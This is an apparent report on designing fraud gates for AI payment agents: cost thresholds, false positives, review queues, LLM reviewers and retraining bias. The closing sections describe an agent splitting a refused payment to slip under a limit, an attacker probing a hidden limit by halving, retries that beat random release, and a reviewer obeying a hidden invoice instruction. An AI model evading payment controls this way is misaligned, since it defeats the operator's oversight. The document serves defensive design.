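Low precision doesn't necessarily make blocking a mistake. Let p be the probability that a payment is bad, L the loss if it is bad and goes through, and C the cost of wrongly blocking it. Allowing the payment has an expected cost of pL, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (L + C)

With L = $500 and C = $10, the threshold is 10 / 510, or about 2%. At that level the gate should block a payment even though 49 of every 50 such payments are legitimate. On the platform above, blocking all 10,890 flagged payments would prevent $450,000 of losses a day and cost $99,900. If each wrongful block cost $100 instead, the threshold would be 17% and the wrongful blocks would cost $999,000 a day, far more than the $450,000 of losses prevented.

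A detector can save money on average even when some of its blocks lose money. Suppose a stricter setting of the same detector catches 750 bad payments and flags 999 legitimate ones. The looser setting catches 150 more bad payments, worth $75,000, but adds 8,991 wrongful blocks, which cost $89,910. The stricter setting is better, although the looser one still saves far more than it costs overall. The operator should apply the 2% threshold to the least suspicious payments it blocks, not to the average across all blocked payments.

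The threshold also depends on the payment amount. If a wrongful block always costs $10, the gate should block a $5 payment only when p exceeds 67%, and a $50,000 payment when p exceeds 0.02%. A single threshold for all amounts would block too many small payments and too few large ones.

### Adding review as a third option

The operator can also pay a person to check a payment. If a review costs $1 and always gives the right answer, the expected costs are:

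| Response | Formula | p = 0.1% | p = 10% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | $500 × p | $0.50 | $50.00 | $475.00 |
| Review | $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Block | $10 × (1 − p) | $9.99 | $9.00 | $0.50 |

Review becomes cheaper than allowing the payment at p = 1/500, or 0.2%. Blocking becomes cheaper than review at p = 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Between those values, review is the cheapest option. The range narrows as reviews become more expensive and disappears when a review costs LC / (L + C), which is $9.80 here. Above that price, the operator should allow or block the payment without review.

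This calculation assumes that the delay during a review costs nothing and that the reviewer is never wrong. The second assumption matters a lot. If reviewers recognise only 80% of bad payments, a review costs $1 plus 20% of the expected loss, and blocking becomes cheaper than review once p exceeds 8.2%, instead of 90%.

The formulas also require calibrated probabilities, meaning that 10% of the payments with p = 10% are bad. Many detectors' scores aren't calibrated. The accounts-payable company holds payments that score above 0.9, but only 17% of its flagged payments are bad, so the packaging payment's score of 0.91 isn't a 91% probability.

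The difference can change the decision. If the company would lose the whole $850, a wrongful block costs $40 and a phone call to the supplier costs $10 of a clerk's time, calling is the best option when the probability is between 1.2% and 75%. The company would therefore block the payment if it took 0.91 as a probability, but would call if it used 17%.

Training data can cause this kind of error. Engineers often train a fraud model on equal numbers of good and bad payments because real examples of fraud are scarce. If such a model gives a payment a 91% probability of being bad, the odds are about 10 to 1. At the company's base rate of 0.5%, the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are about 10 to 199, or a probability of 4.8%. The company can also calibrate scores by checking what share of past payments in each score range were bad.

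### False alarms add up over steps and detectors

Some gates check every step an agent takes. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 40-step task is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

To interrupt only 5% of such tasks, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.13%.

False alarms usually aren't independent, because whatever looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. In the extreme case, 1% of tasks would trigger an alarm at all 40 steps and the rest would trigger none. The average would still be 0.4 false alarms per task, but they would interrupt far fewer tasks. An operator should therefore measure how many tasks its checks interrupt as well as the false alarm rate at each step.

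If a detector can block the accounts-payable agent at any of the nine steps in processing an invoice, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt about 17 of the agent's 200 invoices a day. Blocking only at the payment request would reduce that to two. The detector can still use evidence from the other eight steps to decide whether to block the payment.

The same arithmetic applies when several detectors examine one payment. Srivastava and Paul set each of the seven detectors to flag 10% of legitimate traffic. If the detectors had been independent, together they would have flagged 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. They actually flagged 47%, so the overlap between them reduced the total only slightly. For a combined rate of 10%, seven independent detectors would each have to flag only about 1.5%.

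Requiring two detectors to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. If seven independent detectors each flag 10% of legitimate payments, at least two would flag about 15% of them. But the gate would then miss any loss that only one detector can detect, such as a duplicate charge. Setting one threshold on a combined score, as Srivastava and Paul did, avoids this problem if one strong signal is enough to trigger an alert.

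### What a larger review budget buys

Srivastava and Paul refitted their detectors to four review budgets and measured the share of attacks in Agentic Commerce Bench that they caught. The last three columns below apply their results to 10,000 payments, 50 of them bad, assuming the detectors use the whole budget.

| Review budget | Recall | Bad payments caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
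| 1% | 26% | 13 | 100 | 12% |
| 5% | 44% | 22 | 498 | 4% |
| 10% | 44% | 22 | 995 | 2% |
| 20% | 69% | 35 | 1,990 | 2% |

The detector caught nothing more when the false-alarm budget doubled from 5% to 10%. This is probably because the combined score takes only a limited number of values, so a larger budget may not let the operator lower the threshold to a useful level.

Going from 10% to 20% adds about 80 false alarms for each extra bad payment caught. If each alert leads to a $1 review, the operator spends $80 to save an average of $500, which is worthwhile. If each alert leads to a block that costs $10, the operator spends $800 to save the same amount. With the same detector, the operator can therefore justify a large budget for review but a much smaller one for blocking.

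These figures apply to the benchmark's mix of attacks. An operator that mostly faces duplicate payments would catch far more than the table shows, and one that mostly faces overcharging would catch far less.

### When a review costs more than the payment

In the production traffic behind the benchmark, the median payment was $0.007 and 99% of payments were $0.25 or less. Srivastava and Paul calculated that, at an assumed $1 per review, running the detectors on their test traffic would cost about $130 in reviews and undetected losses to protect $18 of payments, or 7.2 times the payment volume. At $0.10 per review, the cost would still be 1.3 times the volume.

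They then varied the median payment and kept the detectors' error rates and the $1 review fixed:

| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of payment volume |
|---:|---:|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

These results closely fit the formula 0.21 + 0.049/m, where m is the median payment in dollars. The second term is mainly the cost of review, which shrinks relative to the payments as they get larger. By this formula, costs equal the volume protected at a median payment of about $0.06, close to Srivastava and Paul's break-even point of $0.05.

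The remaining 0.21 is mostly losses the detector missed. Few businesses could survive losing a fifth of what they pay out, though Srivastava and Paul compare this to an ordinary fraud operation. The figure is probably so high because nearly 40% of the test sessions contained an attack or an accidental loss. A real operator with fewer bad payments would lose a smaller share.

The review cost, by contrast, looks too low. Each extra dollar per review adds about $118 to the total, which matches the number of clean sessions the detectors flagged, so the calculation seems to leave out the time spent reviewing correct alerts. The detectors also flagged about 528 sessions with accidental double payments, and reviewing those would cost several times as much as reviewing the false alarms.

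### Reviewing the agent instead of the payment

An agent that makes 10,000 payments of $0.007 in a day spends $70. If a person reviewed the 6.5% of clean payments that the detectors might flag, the reviews would cost $650, or $1 each. One daily review of all the agent's activity would cost $1 if it took no longer than reviewing a single payment.

Reviewing agents instead of individual payments also improves precision, because bad payments tend to cluster. In the simulated data from the BIS Innovation Hub's Project Hertha, 0.04% of transactions were illicit, but they involved 1% of accounts. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 3.5% on the transactions and 48% on the accounts. Real detectors would not have identical error rates at both levels, but before any alert, the odds that an account is involved in illicit activity are about 25 times the odds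 that a transaction is illicit.

Stopping a compromised agent also prevents a larger loss than stopping one bad payment, because it saves whatever remains of the agent's budget rather than $0.007. If the agent has $50 left, a $1 review is worthwhile once the probability of compromise exceeds 2%. Srivastava and Paul do not specify how much evidence should accumulate before a review, but this calculation gives a starting point.

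The agent keeps making payments while the evidence builds up, so the operator needs a hard limit on its total spending in the meantime. The accounts-payable company doesn't face this trade-off. Its detector raises about five alerts a day. At $10 each, reviewing 50 days of alerts costs $2,390, while the 40 bad payments among them would have cost about $16,000 at the average invoice amount.

### False-positive figures from cards and bank transfers

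Published false-positive figures are easy to misread because they don't all measure the same thing. The accounts-payable detector flags 2% of legitimate payments, and 83% of its alerts are false. Reports on money laundering often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports that better features raised the precision of a card fraud model from 12% to 41% with recall fixed at 89%. False alarms fell from 7.6 to 1.4 for each fraud caught. Card fraud and detection have both changed since then, but the result shows how much an operator can benefit from fewer false alarms, even without catching more fraud.

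*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) measured false alarms in Daredevil, software that checks a customer's payment card by scanning it with a phone. In a laboratory, Daredevil wrongly flagged 7 of 310 scans of genuine cards, or about 2%. Six of the seven errors disappeared when the tester scanned the card again, so allowing a second attempt would have avoided most wrongful blocks. The software flagged the remaining card every time, so rescanning would not have helped its owner.

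Alerts on UK bank transfers are much rarer. UK Finance, the banking trade body, told the Treasury that banks generated alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. False alarms can't outnumber alerts, so the average false-positive rate was at most about 0.2%, a tenth of the accounts-payable detector's. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gives a similar range of 0.04% to 0.24%, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, but UK Finance supplied those estimates too, so they aren't independent confirmation. The government had first put the number of payments at 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error.

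Precision could still be low because scams are rare too. In 2021, about 1 in 10,000 transfers over the UK's Faster Payments system was a scam in which a fraudster persuaded the customer to send the money. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 4%. The true figure is unknown because UK Finance doesn't count the scams that banks prevent.

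Banks also can't always tell whether an alert was false. One firm in UK Finance's evidence cancels a held payment if it can't resolve the alert by the end of the next business day. It cancelled the payments behind 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payments behind 8% of all alerts, and the firm never learned what happened in the remaining 30%. Some of those customers may have escaped a scam, while others may have made a legitimate payment through another bank.

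### False-positive figures from money-laundering monitoring

Bank monitoring for money laundering has the highest published proportion of false alerts. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that up to 95% of alerts are false in many banks' systems. A paper published by Swift, the bank messaging network, puts the range at roughly 70% to 95% and adds that only 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities. Police can use fewer than 10% of those reports immediately, so fewer than one alert in 100 leads to an immediately useful report, although other reports may become useful later.

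According to Sidley's *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, relied on a survey in which 42% of cases led to a report. This is much higher than Swift's 2% to 10%, but the figures don't contradict each other because the survey measured a later stage of the same process. Banks open a case only after staff have discarded the least convincing alerts.

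The number of alerts an operator accepts also changes the share that are false. In Project Hertha's simulation, only 5% of the 500 most suspicious accounts were innocent. When the model flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent. Both figures describe the same model, so a false-positive figure means little without the recall.

These investigations cost far more than $1. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large US banks, surveyed 15 of them and estimated 21.41 staff hours for each report filed. FinCEN's estimate was 1.98 hours, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*. The banks divided their reporting staff's total hours by the number of reports, so their figure can include work on alerts that didn't result in a report. They also have an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome.

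If Swift's 2% to 10% applied to these banks, there would be 10 to 50 alerts for each report. The average alert would take between 26 minutes and about two hours to investigate, which would cost roughly $17 to $86 at $40 an hour. In the earlier example with a $500 loss and a $10 wrongful block, review was worthwhile only if it cost less than $9.80. Investigations this thorough therefore make sense only for larger losses, or where the law requires them.

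### Who bears the cost of a wrongful block

The party that sets the threshold often pays little when the gate blocks a legitimate transaction. The card study assumed that half of wrongly blocked purchases would not go ahead on the card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on those, so wrongly blocking a €100 purchase costs the bank about €0.88 on average. If the bank has to cover the full €100 when a purchase is fraudulent, it gains on average by blocking whenever the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.9%.

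The shop has more to lose. If it would have made a 20% profit on the sale, it loses €20 whenever a blocked customer leaves, as half of them do, and a false alarm costs the shop and bank together about €10.90 on average. The threshold that minimises their combined losses is 9.8%. A bank that considers only its own costs would also block every purchase with an estimated risk between 0.9% and 9.8%, at the shop's expense.

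The card study also cites a 2015 estimate that wrongly blocked US card sales came to $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the victim of a fraud loses most of the amount, while when a sale is blocked, the shop keeps the goods and the customer may pay another way.

Liability rules can push banks to stop more payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of domestic transfer scams, which raises the bank's own L and so lowers its threshold. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found the expected response. Six of the 12 firms that had not belonged to an earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had. The groups are small, and the evaluators classified the firms' written answers themselves,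 but interviews also pointed to reimbursement as a reason for new controls.

More alerts can be worthwhile when a bank has been too cautious about issuing them. One firm told the evaluators that it had tripled its weekly alerts and that the value of fraud it prevented had almost tripled too. The additional alerts were therefore nearly as productive as the earlier ones. However, firms said that alerts on small one-off payments could overwhelm their staff or inconvenience too many legitimate customers.

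Frontier Economics found that the inconvenience fell mainly on customers who were sending money abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, customers suspected of moving criminal money, and customers who might be vulnerable. It found little evidence of wider harm, and use of Faster Payments continued to grow. But overall growth is a poor measure of the effect on a small group whose payments banks repeatedly stop.

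Since 30 October 2024, a UK bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours, according to the law firm CMS's note *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The draft rules, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), provide for liability for any charges or interest the payer incurs because of the delay. A late payment can also hurt the business waiting for the money, which may have wages to pay.

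In its assessment of these rules, the government estimated a net benefit of £87.7 million, all of it savings from reduced fraud. It discussed delays to legitimate payments but did not put a monetary value on them. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, the government acknowledged in the assessment that delays may affect small businesses more than large ones. Small and medium-sized businesses can opt out if their bank agrees, but they then lose some protection.

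The accounts-payable company's suppliers could face the same problem. Over 50 working days, its gate holds 199 legitimate payments. If these were spread evenly over 400 suppliers, a typical supplier would have at most one late payment in ten weeks. But if they all went to 20 suppliers that bill weekly for irregular amounts, the gate would hold almost every payment to them. The overall false-positive rate would be 2% in both cases, so the company should also calculate the rate for each supplier.

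## Human review of alerts and learning from outcomes

Review was the cheapest response to most suspicious payments, assuming that delay costs nothing and the reviewer is always right. Both assumptions fail once alerts arrive faster than people can examine them. Reviewers' answers also become training data for the next version of the detector, so a mistake in review can affect later payments.

### Waiting time in a review queue

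Alerts arrive at one rate and reviewers clear them at another. A reviewer's load is the first rate divided by the second. If alerts arrive at random and most reviews are short but a few are long, a standard formula for one reviewer gives:

average wait = average review time × load / (1 − load)

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, so one clerk can clear 18 alerts a day. The accounts-payable agent triggers about 4.8 alerts a day. The table shows what happens if the company adds similar agents without adding clerks.

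| Agents | Alerts a day | Load | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.8 | 27% | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 9.6 | 53% | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 14.3 | 80% | 78 minutes |
| 4 | 19.1 | 106% | Keeps growing |

The second agent adds about 15 minutes to the wait and the third adds 56, although each brings the same number of alerts. With four agents, the backlog grows by about one alert a day.

While an alert is waiting for review, the money stays in the company's account and the supplier goes unpaid. The company has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the payment in time. For invoices, the safest default is to keep holding the payment and notify a manager.

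In Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated a team of analysts working under this rule, with unreviewed payments going through when the time ran out. The share of alerts that expired was 2% with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. Matching shifts to the hours when alerts arrive cut the expired share from 52% to 2% without adding staff time. The review times and analysts' accuracy were assumptions, so the exact figures may not apply to a real bank.

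Zeimarani and colleagues also tested a rule that raises the alert threshold as the queue grows. With three analysts, only 12% of its alerts expired, and it stopped 40% of the fraud by value before the money left the victim's account, compared with 24% for a fixed threshold. With six analysts, the fixed threshold did better, partly because it blocked the most suspicious payments without using any analyst time.

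Reviewers should normally start with the alerts that have the largest expected loss, but move up any that are about to expire. Citigroup's London trading firm lost $2.7 million in May 2018 after staff handled alerts in sequence, regardless of size. An exchange had rejected both halves of a client's trade. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the alert about the sale until the market's closing auction had ended.

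### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The same firm had a much larger accident on 2 May 2022. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked only one figure, which should have shown the basket's value. Because a price feed had failed, the system multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58 million, the number the trader expected.

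A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks, and that traders could override only the soft ones. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second pop-up showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

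Later controls suspended most of the remaining orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after the first pop-up. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England.

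One of the soft blocks covered the whole basket and was triggered because the total exceeded $100 million, but the trader could override it like the others. It couldn't display the total without the price feed, so its message was only about missing market data. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident.

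The people monitoring the orders didn't help either. A team covering for absent colleagues failed to escalate 284 live alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and the team didn't send its first email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

A user can dismiss a warning and send the payment anyway, and an agent may do the same if the payment tool accepts a second call with an "override" option. For payments that must never go out, the company should replace warnings with hard limits, and hold the payment if the data needed to check a limit is missing. When a person has to decide, one line comparing the total with the usual amount is more useful than hundreds of lines about its parts.

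### Alert fatigue and reliance on automated advice

Much of the evidence on how people respond to frequent warnings comes from medicine. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems. Many of these overrides were probably correct, since 92% of alerts at one hospital were clinically insignificant. But staff who dismiss nearly every alert may also dismiss the important ones.

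*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined two possible causes of alert fatigue: having too much to sort through, and becoming desensitised to an alert that keeps returning. Fewer alerts would help with overload, while grouping or suppressing repeats would help with desensitisation. In the accounts-payable company, 83% of alerts are false. If most of these false alerts concern the same 20 suppliers, a clerk may start releasing those suppliers' payments without checking them, and a forged invoice in one of their names would then get through.

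People can also trust a computer too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

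The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which compared people's answers before and after they received AI feedback. Incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Answering first may have protected the participants. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this explanation.

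A clerk could therefore record a first opinion of the packaging payment before seeing its score of 0.91. This takes extra time, so the company might require it only for large payments. The clerk would still know that a detector had flagged the payment, unless the company mixed some unflagged payments into the queue.

### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can work through a backlog of alerts at any hour and may resist pressure better than a person. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers withheld warnings about high-risk investments in 16% to 26% of cases, while AI models almost never did. But reviewing an alert also requires finding the evidence for a decision, which is harder than maintaining a warning under pressure.

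*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents on 1,247 security alerts from a simulated attack on a company network. The agents had to search the logs themselves and either dismiss each alert or pass it to an analyst. Five common designs dismissed between 40% and 70% of the alerts caused by attacks. Agents often treated an empty search result as proof that an alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

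The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. Dismissing an alert required stronger evidence. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from attacks. However, attack alerts in the test data were unusually easy to separate from harmless ones. Two types of alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule, chosen with hindsight, that sent only those two types to analysts would have missed five attack alerts, compared with the system's seven, and raised no false alarms.

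Results on fraud are less encouraging. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had an agent investigate 60 simulated payments that were hard for a classifier to label. The agent was right about 39, while applying a threshold to the classifier's score gave the right answer for 43, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent was wrong in six of the eight cases where it disagreed with the classifier, often with a coherent explanation, so a clerk shouldn't accept a decision just because its explanation reads well.

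*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that uses a language model only to explain alerts. A classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs of money laundering, and analysts can investigate about 100. After the bank replaced its old rules with this system, the share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%. The bank introduced the classifier and the written explanations together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The analysts had also read the explanations, which may have influenced their decisions to confirm alerts.

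The main objection to automated review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs from the same company.

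Suppose the accounts-payable agent misreads 100 invoices and the company expects its reviewer model to miss 10% of errors. If both models misread the same confusing layouts, the reviewer might miss 50 of the 100 errors instead of ten. Using models from different companies can help, but again only partly. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the errors of four judges partly cancelled out, and only some judges favoured agents from their own company.

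Giving the reviewing model different evidence is a better protection than using a different brand of model. A reviewer that reads the same invoice as the agent may obey the same instruction hidden in it, but it can't if it sees only the purchase order, the supplier's history and the requested payment. A clerk can also phone the supplier, whose answer doesn't depend on any model's reading of the invoice.

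### Why outcomes mislead the next model

Engineers retrain a detector on past payments and their outcomes, but those outcomes are incomplete in ways that favour the old detector.

Some outcomes arrive late. Pix customers have 80 days to contest a payment. In the accounts-payable company, a clerk confirms a flagged forgery within hours, but a missed one may surface only when the real supplier asks for its money. In 30 working days, the company receives about 30 bad payments, of which the detector catches 24. If engineers retrain it immediately and count every payment without a complaint as legitimate, they train the new version on up to six bad payments labelled as good, the same ones the old version missed. Waiting three months gives more accurate labels, but the detector learns about new frauds three months late.

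Blocked payments leave no outcome to learn from, because nobody reports a theft that didn't happen and a legitimate customer may pay another way without complaining. If engineers label every blocked payment as fraud, the next model will learn to repeat the old one's false alarms with more confidence. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a common arrangement for card payments, in which analysts see only payments with middling scores and software automatically declines those with the highest. A company that uses this arrangement therefore learns least about the payments its model scores as most likely to be fraudulent.

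Reviewed payments aren't a random sample either, because people judge only what the alert model flags, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out. Of the payments the accounts-payable clerks reviewed, 17% were bad, compared with 0.5% of all payments. Recall measured only on the reviewed payments would be 100% instead of 80%.

OCBC's labels come from police orders and analysts' reviews, and 77% of the labelled customers were involved in laundering. To make the data more realistic, Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled customers as innocent examples. Any undetected launderers among them would be counted as innocent.

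### Letting a few flagged payments through

A payment platform can learn whether its blocks are justified by releasing a small random share of low-value flagged payments and waiting for the outcome. Suppose it blocks 1,000 payments a day under $50, averaging $30, and its model estimates that 80% are bad. It releases 2%, or 20 a day. If the estimate is right, 16 of these are bad, and the platform loses $480 a day, or $14,400 in 30 days.

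In return, the platform gets 600 outcomes, enough to measure the share of bad payments to within about three percentage points once customers have had time to report fraud. If the share were 20%, the platform would be wrongly blocking 800 payments a day, which would cost $8,000 at $10 each. Letting the 200 bad payments through would cost only $6,000, so the platform would save $2,000 a day by no longer blocking this group. When engineers retrain the model, they should count each released payment 50 times, because it represents 50 payments that the gate might have released.

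The sample provides little information about large payments, which may attract different criminals. The platform should have people investigate a random selection of those instead. It should also exclude payments it is legally barred from making, and bear the losses itself rather than leave them to customers.

The gate has to make the random choice once per purchase rather than on each attempt. An agent that retried a blocked payment 50 times, with a fresh 2% chance each time, would have a 64% chance of getting it through. The gate can prevent this by storing its decision with the request identifier.

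Finding missed fraud through random review costs more. Only ten of the accounts-payable company's 9,761 unflagged payments were bad, so clerks would have to check about 976 to find one. At $10 each, that is $9,760 to find a bad payment worth about $400. Sampling more heavily just below the alert threshold should find more bad payments for the same money, as long as engineers correct for the uneven sampling.

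### Retuning the threshold and running it silently

Thresholds need regular review because payments, fraud and staffing all change. In March 2020, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%, because markets had become volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the accident in May 2022. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. A temporary change should therefore revert on a set date unless someone renews it.

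Operators can also use statistical tests to detect drift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes tests that monitor a model's predictions and trigger retraining when the predictions change. A retrained model shouldn't start blocking payments automatically, though, because a broken data feed or an attacker may have caused the change.

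Engineers choose a threshold using payments old enough to have reliable outcomes, then test it by replaying later payments that the model hasn't seen. They should check the number of alerts as well as the errors, since a threshold that catches more fraud may also produce more alerts than the clerks can review.

The new detector then scores live payments while the old one still controls the gate. This can reveal problems that a replay may miss, such as slow lookups or fields that arrive too late. The trial should cover the whole route from the agent to the bank. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and not following trades through several of them.

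Clerks can save time by reviewing only the payments on which the two detectors disagree, plus a few on which they agree. The accounts-payable company handles 2,000 payments in ten working days, enough to measure a 2% false-positive rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But only about ten of those payments would be bad. If the new detector caught eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The company can add old or invented frauds to the test, but these may not resemble future frauds.

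After the silent trial, the new detector can control a small share of payments, with the old threshold kept as a fallback in case complaints or waiting times rise. The silent trial refuses no payments, so it can't show how agents will respond to refusals.

### When an agent learns why it was refused

Suppose the gate refuses the accounts-payable agent's $850 packaging payment, with a message that payments to new accounts can't exceed $500. The agent might split the payment into $450 and $400. It may simply be trying to finish its task. The log then contains one refusal and two ordinary-looking payments. A count of refusals would suggest that the agent had learned to comply, and a model trained on the separate payments might learn that both amounts are normal.

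An attacker who controls the agent can use refusals to find a hidden limit. The attacker could locate a limit between $0 and $2,000 to within a dollar in 11 requests by halving the remaining range after each answer.

Refusing a payment without giving a reason also causes problems, because an honest agent can't supply a missing purchase order if the refusal doesn't mention it. The gate can explain faults that the agent should fix and return only a reference number for suspected fraud. It should link every later request to the original invoice and add up the amounts, so that a refused payment split in two still counts as one payment. For training, engineers should label the whole series of attempts and separate requests made after a refusal from those made before the agent had information about the rule.
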